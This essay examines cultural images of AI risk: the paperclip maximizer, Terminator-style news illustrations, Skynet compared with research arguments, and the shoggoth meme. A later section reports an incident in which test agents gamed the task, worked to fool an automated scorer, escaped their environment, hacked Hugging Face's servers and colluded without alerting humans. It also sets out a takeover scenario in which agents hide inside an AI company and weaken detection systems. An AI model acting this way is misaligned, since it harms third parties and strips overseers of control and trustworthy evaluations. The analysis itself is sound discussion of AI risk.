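The Rhizome reviewer reads Bostrom's example as a horror story about accumulation and complains that Bostrom doesn't extend his criticism to the economic system behind the AI race. Two science fiction writers had made similar arguments in 2017. In an essay for BuzzFeed News, Ted Chiang responded to Elon Musk's example of an AI that covers the world in strawberry fields. He argued that technology companies already pursue growth just as single-mindedly, and that their leaders were imagining a machine that behaves the way they do. Charles Stross, speaking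 at a hacker conference in Leipzig, described corporations as old, slow AIs and argued that they all have to bring in revenue, whatever they claim to be for.

Much of this comparison works. Profit is a single number that leaves out a great deal of harm, and companies need revenue whatever they make, which is a fair example of instrumental convergence. But companies lack overwhelming power. They are made up of people who can refuse, resign or testify in court, and they need living customers. They resemble a paperclip maximizer whose chance of taking over the world is too small to make an attempt worthwhile.

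The comparison with companies supports taking AI risk seriously, although people sometimes use it to dismiss that risk as a distraction from capitalism. If companies already neglect harms that don't appear in their accounts, that is a reason to worry about the goals they will give to machines more powerful than themselves.

*Is AI the Paperclip?* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes the technology writer Nicholas Carr, who again changes what the parts of the story stand for. Carr thinks it works better as a fable than as a thought experiment: "It's not really about AIs making paperclips. It's about people making AIs." In his view, people are harvesting the world's resources to improve AI, so AI is the paperclip and we are the maximizers. This is a memorable criticism of the industry's demand for resources. But investors want a return and can stop funding AI, whereas a true maximizer would never stop. Carr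 has also changed what the story is about, so he can be entirely right without affecting Bostrom's argument.

Erik J. Larson makes a more direct criticism in *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, October 2026). He thinks we learn less about artificial intelligence from such thought experiments than about our own intuitions and fears. The essay begins with famous examples from other fields. Leibniz imagined walking inside a thinking machine as if it were a mill and finding only moving parts, with nothing to explain perception. Einstein, at 16, wondered what he would see if he could run alongside a beam of light.

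These two examples suggest a way to test Larson's criticism. Einstein's question led to a theory that physicists could check by measurement, whereas people still accept or reject Leibniz's conclusion largely according to whether they share his intuition. Part of the paperclip argument can be checked without relying on anyone's fears. If an agent cares only about paperclips and is powerful enough, it can make more of them by taking people's resources. But the story doesn't show whether real training will produce such an agent. Larson's criticism applies to someone who feels sure of the answer after hearing the story, because that person is relying on intuition.

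### The Riemann hypothesis, without the catastrophe

In an older example credited to Marvin Minsky, an AI takes over the Earth's resources to prove the Riemann hypothesis. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved it. The timeline in his announcement begins on October 6, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says they finished on November 16. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Two organizations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the day after the announcement, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Claude did not take over the Earth's resources in the process, as the AI does in Minsky's example.

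So an AI can help solve this famous problem without trying to seize anything. This fits what Yudkowsky wrote in 2001, when he expected no disaster from an AI that treated the proof as one task among others. It is evidence against the cruder retellings, in which a hard enough request is dangerous by itself.

Bostrom worried that an AI would never be certain that it had finished and would go on checking forever. Mathematicians faced a small version of this problem with the proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that they ran several different proof-checking programs, so a mistake could survive only if all of them failed. They then accepted the result, whereas an agent that cared only about having a correct proof would have seen the remaining doubt as a reason to build more computers.

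But nobody has yet tried Minsky's experiment, in which the machine works alone and decides what resources it needs. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and didn't simply type "Solve Riemann". Alpöge himself gives Claude more of the credit, saying that he steered the two of them to the right setting but that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

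We also can't infer much from the quiet outcome about a far more capable system. A paperclip maximizer with little chance of taking over the world would behave like a hard-working manufacturer, and a weak proof maximizer would behave like a hard-working mathematician. A well-aligned assistant would look much the same, so a month or two of good behavior is poor evidence about which kind of system we have.

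Yudkowsky was alarmed by the proof anyway. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he calls the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI and notes that only a week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. He thinks the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything that can be definitely tested, including improving AI. He compares the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent, which is not yet weapons-grade but comes from a process that could enrich it further. His argument is about capability, one of the four premises behind the paperclip maximizer. The proof makes that premise more believable but leaves open whether a more capable system would care about people.

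## Why are stories about AI illustrated with Terminators and robots?

IFLScience illustrated its article on the paperclip maximizer with a robot army, though the argument has no robots in it. Editors put similar pictures above stories about chatbots, medical software and stock prices, and they choose from a small set. Some show a metal skull with red eyes, taken from the Terminator films or imitating them. Others show a smooth white robot with a human face, often in a thinking pose, or a brain glowing blue in the dark.

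*Better Images of AI* (Dihal and Duarte, 2023), a guide for people who make or choose such pictures, adds several more. Columns of falling computer code come from the Matrix films. A robot's finger reaching toward a human one copies Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam* and presents either the machine or its maker as divine, depending on which hand takes God's place. Beth Singler, who studies religious ideas about AI, collected 79 versions of that picture. According to AI Myths' *AI equals shiny humanoid robots*, the human hand was white in all of them and male in 78.

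The style of these pictures is much older than the AI systems they now illustrate. Maggie Mustaklem of the Oxford Internet Institute, interviewed in 2024 for the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, thinks it developed in the computer graphics of the late 1980s and early 1990s. She hasn't studied its origins in depth, but her impression is that the pictures have only become more lifelike since then.

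### From the picture library to the page

A language model is harder to photograph than a flood or an election. It is a very large set of numbers in a data center, and a photograph of the data center looks like a warehouse. Picture editors therefore have to use people, screens and symbols.

The desk also has little time. Mustaklem says that newsrooms usually have a separate department for visual communication, and that the journalist who wrote a story would very rarely help choose the final photo. The person choosing it may therefore not know that the story has no robots in it. In a Washington Post report reposted by the AI Incident Database, Tony Elkins of the Poynter Institute, a journalism non-profit, says that news organizations have cut their visual staff since the 2008 recession and filled the gap with cheap stock images.

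Illustrators make stock pictures before anyone has written the articles that will use them, so a picture sells best if it suits many articles and turns up in many searches. Mind Matters' *Fearing the Terminator, Missing the Obvious* (2025), a review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, used an Adobe Stock picture titled "Cybersecurity big data, robots ai innovation idea", which covers about five subjects but not human extinction.

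In 2022 the newsletter AI Snake Oil searched the picture library Shutterstock for "artificial intelligence" and found humanoids or robots in 11 of the first 20 results. An editor with no preference for robots could easily have picked one of those pictures. Marina Adami, the journalist who interviewed Mustaklem, admits she has used such pictures herself because an abstract robot looks like a safe option.

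### How common are they?

For years nobody had properly counted how often news stories about AI were illustrated with robots and brains. In her 2022 project note *The robot or the brain?*, the communication researcher Irina Lock described the evidence as anecdotal. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Journal of Science Communication*, is the most detailed count so far.

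The study covered six national German newspapers and magazines, including *Der Spiegel* and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, in 2019 and in the year from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The sample was 589 illustrated articles with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the headline or subtitle, and they contained 818 pictures. Three trained coders recorded the main objects in each picture, so a photograph of a scientist beside a robot counted as one person and one robot. The coders also recorded what kind of AI each article discussed, to see whether the pictures matched the text.

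| | 2019 | Nov 2022 to Oct 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrated articles | 125 | 464 |
| Pictures | 150 | 668 |
| Objects in the pictures | 219 | 1,009 |
| People, as a share of objects | 44% | 45% |
| Robots | 16% | 7% |
| Computers | 9% | 13% |

The people pictured were usually the article's subjects, such as scientists, managers and musicians. Robots became less common after ChatGPT appeared, and Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues suggest that journalists who had used the program stopped imagining AI as an android. Picture desks could also show ChatGPT itself. ChatGPT and computer chips each made up 19 percent of the computer elements in the later period.

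These percentages are shares of objects rather than pictures, so they slightly understate how common robots were. The coders found 67 robots in the 668 later pictures, so at most about one picture in ten had a robot. In 2019, the maximum was nearly one in four.

Most of the pictures weren't meant to show AI itself. Only 23 percent of the later ones were, and if nearly all the robots were in that group, they appeared in as many as four in ten of those pictures. An earlier study by Kong, summarized by Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues, fits this pattern. People appeared in 72 percent of the AI images in the *New York Times* and 85 percent of those in *China Daily*, but pictures of AI applications typically showed a humanoid robot. *The thousand faces of images in AI news* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used software to sort news pictures from the website AITopics and found that robots were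 the most common type. The paper doesn't name all the outlets, so it is hard to know how much weight to give this finding. Still, all three studies are compatible with the idea that editors show people when they can and often choose a robot when they have to show AI itself.

Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues also report no striking mismatch between pictures and text. I would put this more cautiously, since their own figures can be read less favorably.

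The researchers consider a robot suitable for articles on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, because engineers often use that method in robotics. In the later period, robots made up 30 percent of the objects illustrating reinforcement learning (3 of only 10) and 8 percent of those illustrating generative AI, the kind that produces text or images (37 of 446). Yet roughly half of all the robots came with articles about programs like ChatGPT, which have no bodies.

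The study can't show how many of the robots were Terminators because its coding instructions, *Codebook on Visualizations of Artificial Intelligence in News Media Coverage* (2024), have no code for science fiction or film stills, though they include codes for angels, bulls and labyrinths. A brain counts as a human body part, so some of the "people" in the table may be brains. The coders also gave a magazine's largest picture the same weight as a small portrait. The sample leaves out tabloids and websites, so Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues warn against applying the results to other media or countries.

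We have only people's impressions of how often stories about AI are illustrated with Terminators. BBC News' *Why Terminator*, from 2019, mentions many outlets that used stills from the films for stories about fairly small advances. Chubb and Çetin, two advisers to the Better Images of AI project, wrote in 2022 that the Terminator was the most common picture in coverage of a Google employee's claim that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nick Hilden, in *How new science fiction could help us improve AI*, that every article about its early work on the subject came with a picture of a Terminator.

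"Every" is probably an exaggeration, but two of these three complaints concern stories about machines that become conscious or threaten humanity. Pictures of Terminators may well be common in those stories and rare elsewhere. That would explain why people who work on AI risk feel they see Terminators everywhere, while the images counted across all AI coverage mostly show scientists and managers.

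### Who objects, and why

BBC News spoke to several AI researchers in the week that *Terminator: Dark Fate* opened. Joanna Bryson, then at the University of Bath, said she skips over Terminator pictures as she would adverts. Neil Lawrence of Cambridge said he assumes that articles with such pictures are clickbait. Bryson objected that pictures of robots hide the people responsible for AI. She wanted the press to show the cubicles of the people who develop it, and to stop treating it as something dug out of the ground or found on Mars.

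Two others objected to the films because they thought the danger was remote. Edward Grefenstette, then at Facebook, said that uncontrollable, all-powerful AI was "not going to happen". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thought superintelligence was very far off and worried more about surveillance, inequality and war. Bengio has since become one of the best-known scientists warning about loss of control, so that objection is now less convincing.

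Yudkowsky dislikes the Terminator comparison for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks the danger is real but that the films explain it wrongly. The paperclip maximizer kills people without any feeling about them. When an editor illustrates his argument with a metal skull and glowing eyes, the picture suggests a machine that hates people, which is the misunderstanding Yudkowsky has spent years trying to correct.

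People who find the talk of extinction overblown have their own complaints about these images. In early 2026 *Der Spiegel* published a cover story on "deadly intelligence", with an AI-generated head that was half human and half metal skull, with one blue eye and one glowing red sensor. Matthias Kettemann and Frederik Efferenn of the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin responded in the institute's *Forget the “killing machine”* (2026). "Only what looks like an agent can be feared like one," they wrote. They think the frightening face draws attention away from software that already helps decide who gets a loan or a job.

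Mustaklem objects to illustrating articles about language models with robots, which she compares to putting a photo of a pear on an article about apples. Her objection doesn't depend on any view about extinction.

These critics would not agree on a replacement. A photograph of programmers in their cubicles would suit Bryson, and probably Kettemann and Efferenn, because it shows people in charge. But it would undercut an article warning that those programmers may lose control of what they are building.

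### Better Images of AI

Duarte's project, Better Images of AI, opened a free picture library in December 2021. The following year its team held roundtables and workshops with more than 100 people from technology, the media, education and the arts. One participant, a researcher from Nigeria, had been unable to think of an illustration for a report on African women in AI "beyond brains and neurons and blue".

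In the resulting guide, Dihal and Duarte advise against using the color blue, falling code, human brains, science fiction references, white robots, white men in suits, human-looking AI, and versions of the *Creation of Adam*. They also offer four criteria. "Honesty" means showing only what the technology can do, and "humanity" means showing the people who make and use it. "Specificity" means matching the picture to the type of AI or the effect under discussion. "Necessity" means asking whether the story needs a picture of AI at all, since an article about AI in farming can show a farm.

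Necessity is the easiest of the four to apply because it requires no new artwork. The German newspapers already did something similar when they printed a portrait of the person in the story.

Honesty is a harder criterion to apply, because Dihal and Duarte don't want pictures to extrapolate into "an unlikely future", and somebody has to decide which futures are unlikely. Their guide, from February 2023, describes AI technologies as highly specialized. In it, they object to pictures of robots tackling difficult mathematics on a blackboard because such pictures encourage people to expect human-like intelligence soon. AI systems have since become very good at difficult mathematics, so the misleading parts of that picture are now the robot and the blackboard. The criterion also leaves little room for illustrating dangers that do not exist yet. If an article warns about superintelligence, a picture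 limited to what today's systems can do doesn't show its subject.

Ben Wodecki's *AI's image problem* reports that *Time* and *The Washington Post* have used the library's pictures. Duarte told him that some larger publications now commission similar pictures of their own. AI4Media, a European research project, paid for three artists and ran an open call, which together added 14 images about subjects such as human labor and resource extraction. Wageningen University & Research's *How to depict artificial intelligence?* recommends the guide to academics. The project also advised on a 38-page playbook for making pictures of AI from archive material, according to AIhub's *Playbook released with guidance on creating images of AI* (2025).

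It's hard to tell how much difference this has made. Duarte has an obvious interest in the answer, and the fall in robot pictures in Germany had other likely causes, mainly ChatGPT. The library is also small for its purpose. Mustaklem, who admires it, looked there for pictures for a healthcare client and found none that worked. Dihal and Duarte say they lack the funding to meet demand.

### Do editors need pictures that readers recognize?

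The Reuters Institute's interview and Wodecki's article open with the same picture from the library, a collage of mirrors reflecting human figures. Its title, *Data is a Mirror of Us*, explains the idea, but someone scrolling past without reading the caption could easily think the article was about fashion or identity, a mistake they wouldn't make with a metal skull.

A BBC News article reported the researchers' complaints at length under a picture of a Terminator. It ended with the editor's case for such pictures, asking readers to be honest about whether they would have clicked without the killer robot photo. Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* defends the films more broadly, arguing that popular culture reaches people who will never read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which the writer admits to having only skimmed.

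This argument is reasonable for a story about machines escaping human control, where a Terminator roughly fits the subject. It is much weaker for a story about mortgage software, where a killer robot misleads readers about what the article covers. The German papers also did without robots in at least nine out of ten of their later pictures. Editors helped make the robot recognizable by printing it for decades, and new images can also become familiar enough to print, as ChatGPT's screen did within a year.

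Neither side has shown what readers click on. BBC News only asked the question, and Mustaklem only suggests that more accurate pictures might increase engagement by making stories easier to understand. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues cite research suggesting that journalists may care more about a picture's composition, emotion or symbolism than about exactly what it shows. If so, a guide that explains why pictures of robots are inaccurate won't persuade many journalists unless the alternatives are also striking.

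### When AI draws the robot

Image generators could have ended editors' dependence on stock libraries by making any picture on request, but an early test was discouraging. AI Snake Oil's *Generative AI models generate AI hype* (2022) describes giving Stable Diffusion four prompts: "artificial intelligence", "artificial intelligence in healthcare", "artificial intelligence in science", and a request for a news cover image about AI. The test used 20 pictures for each prompt, leaving out a few nonsensical ones. For every prompt, over 90 percent of the pictures contained humanoids. Naming a field hardly helped, as only one of the 20 healthcare pictures had anything to do with healthcare.

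The writers suspected that the generator had learned the cliché from stock pictures, because such tools sometimes reproduced stock libraries' watermarks. But only 11 of 20 results from Shutterstock itself showed humanoids or robots, so the generator seemed to exaggerate the cliché. They recommended asking for a scene instead of a concept, such as a doctor looking at a medical scan on a computer. When they replaced "artificial intelligence" with "machine learning", the robots disappeared, but most of the pictures were unusable.

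That test covered only 80 pictures from one early model, and generators have improved enormously since. The closest thing to a newer test came in 2024, when Adami asked ChatGPT for a single image of recent developments in AI and got a futuristic city full of robots and blue screens. One picture can't show how often this happens, so it's unclear whether today's generators still favor robots.

AI-generated pictures also reach newsrooms that don't want them. In January 2025 the satirical newspaper *The Onion* removed an artwork after learning that part of it came from an AI-generated Shutterstock image. Its chief executive, Ben Collins, blamed stock services "flooded with AI slop" (quoted in Willison 2025). Other editors use such pictures knowingly. Nieman Lab republished an essay by the media scholar Rasmus Kleis Nielsen (2024) on how news coverage contributes to AI hype, and said it added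 a Midjourney picture of newspapers feeding a dystopian machine "because irony is fun".

DW Innovation's *The Visual AI Revolution That Isn't Yet*, published in 2026 by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, found that AI-generated images were still rare in quality journalism, and large news organizations have mostly avoided them. The exceptions include the Slovak newspaper *Denník N* and the American site The Bulwark. Outlets that use generated images often do so to avoid generic stock photos. By contrast, Duarte sees YouTubers and bloggers generating robots that repeat the old clichés in new colors. Some invented a robot to represent Google's Gemini, and it spread so widely that even professionals mistook it for official artwork.

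*Der Spiegel*, a leading magazine and one of the six in the German study, fits neither pattern, because it used an image generator to make a more elaborate version of the cliché for its cover. Weekly magazines plan their covers carefully, so a rushed picture desk or a poor choice of stock photos is unlikely to explain the image. The editors probably chose a metal skull because they thought it fit a story about AI in war and the fear that machines will escape human control.

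## How much does Skynet resemble what researchers warn about?

Skynet never appears on screen in the first two Terminator films. They mostly show androids chasing people, and the audience learns about the AI behind the androids from a few lines of dialogue. Whether AI risk is "like Terminator" depends largely on whether the comparison is to the androids or to Skynet as the dialogue describes it.

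### What Skynet does

In *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future explains that the US military connected Skynet, a powerful new defense computer, to everything and trusted it to run everything. Skynet became a "new order of intelligence", decided that all people were a threat, including those on its own side, and started a nuclear war. By 2029, the survivors had defeated it. In a last effort, it sent an android back to 1984 to kill the mother of the resistance's leader before his birth.

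*Terminator 2* (1991) explains how Skynet's war on humans begins. A company called Cyberdyne supplies computers for stealth bombers, which then fly without crews and with a perfect record. Congress funds Skynet, and on August 4, 1997 it takes over strategic defense from human commanders. It learns very fast and becomes self-aware on August 29. Its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet fires its missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home, and three billion people die.

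According to Slow Boring, the journalist Matthew Yglesias's newsletter, the first two Terminator films give Skynet slightly different motives. In the first, Skynet decides on its own that people are a threat, while in the second they actually are a threat to it because they are trying to switch it off.

### Feature by feature

| Feature | In the films | In the research argument | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
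| Self-awareness | Skynet attacks soon after becoming self-aware | Consciousness makes no difference to the danger | Poor |
| Hatred | Skynet sees people as a threat, and shows contempt only in a later film | An AI could kill people without any feeling about them | Poor for the popular image, fair for the first two scripts |
| Self-preservation | Skynet strikes when its operators try to switch it off | Most goals give an AI a reason to avoid shutdown | Good |
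| Control of weapons | The military hands over its nuclear forces | An AI might gain weapons but might not need them | Partial |
| Humanoid robots | Androids hunt the survivors | An AI needs no body | Poor |
| A war humans can win | The resistance defeats Skynet | People would probably lose to a superintelligence, perhaps without a fight | Poor |

Skynet most resembles what researchers warn about when its operators try to pull the plug, a scene that illustrates instrumental convergence. They try what Neil deGrasse Tyson proposed for the paperclip maximizer, and they fail because Skynet has already predicted what they will do and has the means to stop them.

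The films also give a believable account of how Skynet gets its weapons. The military hands them over because the unmanned bombers have worked so well, much as researchers fear that people will hand decisions to AI under competitive pressure. *Terminator 3* (2003) adds that destroying Cyberdyne's research only delayed Skynet. Slow Boring calls this realistic, because a military competing with Russia and China would not abandon such a project after one act of sabotage.

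Self-awareness matters much less than the films suggest. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* points out that being hit by a driverless car hurts just as much whether or not the car is conscious. An AI can have goals in the same limited sense as a heat-seeking missile, which is dangerous without having an inner life. An AI would, however, have to know that people could switch it off before it could plan to stop them. That is a kind of self-knowledge, but it requires no feelings and needn't arrive at a single moment, as Skynet's self-awareness does.

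The same article says a dangerous AI would need only an internet connection, since it could make money and pay people to do physical work for it. Nuclear missiles are one of many possible routes to catastrophe. Slow Boring adds that a computer can obviously fire a missile, so objections about how badly today's robots walk don't apply to the missile attack that kills three billion people in the story.

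The war is the most misleading feature. Skynet is supposed to be a new order of intelligence, yet it fights for decades with guns and tanks and loses. In a summary of AI risk published in *The Conversation*, the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong wrote that the Terminator is strong, armored and relentless but lacks the one trait worth worrying about, "extreme intelligence". Armstrong also wrote a story in which a program on a laptop is more dangerous than the Terminator sent to destroy it. The Terminator shoots its way into a university IT department, but before it can fire the last bullet, the program offers to help the Terminator's master if it is spared.

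### The case for "it's not like Terminator"

Many people who warn about AI preemptively reject the comparison to Skynet. In a 2016 TED talk, transcribed by Digitalcast, Sam Harris called the army of malicious robots a caricature. He said machines would not become "spontaneously malevolent". The danger was that they would be so much more competent than us that the slightest difference between their goals and ours could destroy us. He compared this to how people treat ants. We don't hate them, and sometimes step over them, but we will destroy an anthill to put up a building.

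This summarizes the research argument well and helps listeners look for the danger in the right place. Someone who expects malice may feel safe with a friendly chatbot, and one who expects robots may feel safe as long as robots are clumsy. The denial is also a reply to skeptics who use the film to dismiss the whole subject. For example, Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* puts Skynet alongside HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and argues that fears of a takeover reflect a misunderstanding of AI and distract from likelier risks.

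The denial is partly wrong about the films, though. For the essay *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (2022), a blogger called skluug went back to the dialogue and found that Skynet acts because it sees people as a threat, not out of spontaneous hatred. skluug suspects that critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine calls humanity a plague. The later Terminator films give the critics more support, since by *Terminator Genisys* (2015) Skynet is lecturing humans about their hypocrisy. But in the two films that made it famous, Skynet is a cold machine that removes an obstacle, which is close to the alternative Harris offered.

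### The case for "stop saying it's not"

skluug's own argument has two steps. People may build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. Those two possibilities make rogue AI a plausible film plot, and they are also why researchers worry. The essay began as a response to a podcast from March 2021, in which Yglesias asked the journalist Kelsey Piper whether the threat in *Terminator 2* was real. Piper said AI risk didn't look much like the film, and that stories about robots who loathe humanity had damaged work on the problem. skluug would have answered yes, apart from the time travel.

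The essay's main claim is that the denial misleads people more than the film does. If a speaker says "it's not like Terminator" and then describes machines wiping out humanity, listeners may think they have misunderstood or that the speaker is hiding something. In a later post, *Followup on Terminator*, skluug recalled that Piper preferred a comparison to the cigarette company Philip Morris. That comparison fits a company that profits from a harmful product, but it leaves out the possibility that the product might act against everyone, including the company.

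Writers who deny that AI risk resembles the Terminator can also misdescribe the risk. skluug cites a Vox article by Dylan Matthews, headlined with the claim that an AI disaster would be creepier than the Terminator. Matthews describes a scenario by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek influence, and takes this to mean that they become very persuasive. Christiano replied that he had meant influence over resources in general, with control of the military as "a central example", so the article had left out the part of his scenario that most resembled the film.

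These examples show that the denial can mislead, but not that it misleads more people than the film does, and skluug had only impressions of how audiences react. One commenter, Aryeh Englander, reported that the comparison made the risk feel real to people and seldom made it seem less plausible. But he recommended pointing out the differences immediately, so his experience supports making the comparison with corrections, not simply answering yes. Another commenter, Mauricio, thought engineers and policy staff were more likely to be put off and might conclude that the speaker had got the idea from a film. A third suggested testing different messages on real audiences, which nobody in the exchange had done.

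skluug gave ground on two points. Calling the denial "fundamentally dishonest" had been too strong, because whether one thing is "like" another is subjective and busy people judge an idea quickly. The "most glaring hole" in the essay was the robots. Someone who hears "yes, like Terminator" will probably picture a metal skeleton walking over human skulls, and as another commenter complained, the films spend hours on fights that people win for every few minutes on the real problem. skluug had answered part of this already. If humans would have no chance against a superintelligence, then the honest correction is "worse than Terminator", and there would be no film.

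Much of the disagreement disappears once people say which machine they mean. Armstrong and Harris are right about the android, and skluug is right about the defense network. Slow Boring suggests a reply for parties that separates the two: the worry is that a system designed to defend a country will decide humanity is the threat, not that androids will come with shotguns. This gives the listener a fairly accurate idea of the argument.

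### "Skynet Day"

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An Associated Press story, *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026), said the news was sending "a chill around the world" on July 22 and called "Skynet Day" the new shorthand for that date. The story quotes nobody who had used the phrase, so it is unclear how widely the phrase had spread.

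"Skynet Day", July 22, is the date of the alarm. The attack began on July 11 and ended by July 13. But the label soon became attached to the attack, and OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, dates the break-in to July 22.

Kellman and Bahr wrote that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand", and doubted that the director, James Cameron, had meant to warn anyone, since the idea supposedly came to him in a fever dream. They also offered other films for comparison, including *Jurassic Park*, in which the velociraptors learn to open a door. That is a better picture of the escape than anything Skynet does, but it doesn't explain what the agents wanted once they were out.

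### What the agents were after

The best evidence on that comes from three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

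Each agent received a piece of software with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but some with impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for others, and about 1,200 eventually joined in.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden data without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check their records and fail any agent that had cheated, so they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mostly hoping to find clues there. OpenAI had never switched on the check they were worried about.

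Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven expressed interest in the scorer, and it was the main motive for about 60. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Wanting to help other agents came up in 21 cases, and hostility toward people was not among the motives listed.

These figures are rough. The records were so long that the investigators had AI agents classify them, and the investigators had no time to check the results carefully. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the two models behind the attack, and they noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. It may have made the agents' motives look more innocent than they were. But the agents' interest in the scorer also appears throughout the messages and explains why they kept working after they had the answers.

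The agents were unsafe despite their innocent motives. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but they rarely stopped. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." None tried to alert a human. Their scruples could be selective. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, although they would have sent the email from a computer that agents had already hacked.

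### Would Skynet have volunteered?

The agents often acted against self-preservation, the trait in which Skynet is closest to the research argument. Some of their experiments were likely to ruin the run of whichever agent tried them, so the agents recruited volunteers. One message told a volunteer to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath". Several agents ended their own runs this way to get information for the rest. Many of them believed they had already spoiled their chance of passing, so they had less to lose, and some agreed only under pressure.

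This fits instrumental convergence better than it seems to, because an agent's own survival matters less when others can carry on the project. The first organizer on the message board passed its notes to a newcomer that had more time left, so shutting down one agent would not have stopped the work.

The incident also did little to test whether agents would resist shutdown. Most of the leading agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and had no opportunity to resist. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, some assumed that a service had failed and decided to wait. The more Skynet-like reports from that summer have weaker evidence behind them. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a Reuters story, based on unnamed sources, about an OpenAI agent that left notes explaining how agents could free themselves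 from the company's constraints. Reuters could not establish whether this was connected to the July attack.

### Which image fits better?

The paperclip maximizer is a better guide than Skynet to why the agents attacked. They were trying to get a passing score, which has no value in itself, and they treated another company's servers as a means of getting it. Someone who knew only the Terminator films would have looked for a machine that felt threatened by people, instead of asking, as the paperclip story suggests, what the agents were being scored on.

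But a paperclip maximizer has one fixed goal and no doubts. These agents hesitated, argued and vetoed each other's plans, and some gave up their own score to help the others. Their motive was more like that of students who break into a school office to find out how an exam will be marked, and get so absorbed in the scheme that they forget they could have handed in the answers. The comparison far understates the scale, because 700 agents worked together and took over a company's servers in two days.

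Skynet fits better as a picture of where such behavior could lead. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier. In her scenario, agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, bring newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect it. The company gives them more and more of its work, and governments and militaries come to depend on them too. She thought agents would probably be capable of the first step by early 2027.

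This is a personal judgment, and each later step could fail. The agents she studied were trying to fool a scorer and gave little thought to hiding from people. But her scenario has the same order of events as *Terminator 2*, in which people hand over control because the system works well and try to take it back too late. It is even closer to *Terminator 3*, in which the heroes set out to destroy Skynet's central computer and discover that there isn't one, because the program is already running on thousands of machines.

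## What does the shoggoth with a smiley face say about language models?

The paperclip maximizer and Skynet are older than chatbots, and people have had to stretch the comparison to apply them to chatbots. The shoggoth meme, which shows a monster wearing a smiley-face mask, appeared a month after ChatGPT as a comment on how developers make such systems presentable.

People use the picture to claim that a language model is alien, that its friendly manner is superficial, or that something underneath has aims of its own. These claims need separate tests, because a model could be very strange, or its friendliness superficial, without anything underneath having aims.

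### Lovecraft's imitators

H. P. Lovecraft wrote *At the Mountains of Madness* in 1931, and the magazine *Astounding Stories* published it in 1936. Explorers in Antarctica find the ruined city of the Old Ones, an alien race that made shoggoths to do its heavy work. A shoggoth is a mass of jelly about 15 feet across that can form eyes, limbs or a mouth as needed. The Old Ones controlled them by hypnosis, but over millions of years the shoggoths developed unsteady minds of their own and rebelled. The Old Ones won that war but kept using shoggoths because they could no longer create new life, and the shoggoths eventually destroyed them.

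*The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, an essay comparing the meme with Lovecraft's story, points out that Lovecraft gives no motive for the shoggoths' revolt. His narrator says their will "echoed the will of the Old Ones without always obeying it". When the explorers arrive, the shoggoths are still copying their dead masters' carvings, and their only voice is an imitation of their masters'.

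The drawing uses the shoggoth's strangeness, and the mask hints at its talent for imitation, but the slavery and the revolt are left out. Readers who know the story may think of the revolt anyway. According to the essay, the artist wanted a recognizable symbol for something inhuman and incomprehensible, and thought of a shoggoth.

### From a Twitter reply to a laptop sticker

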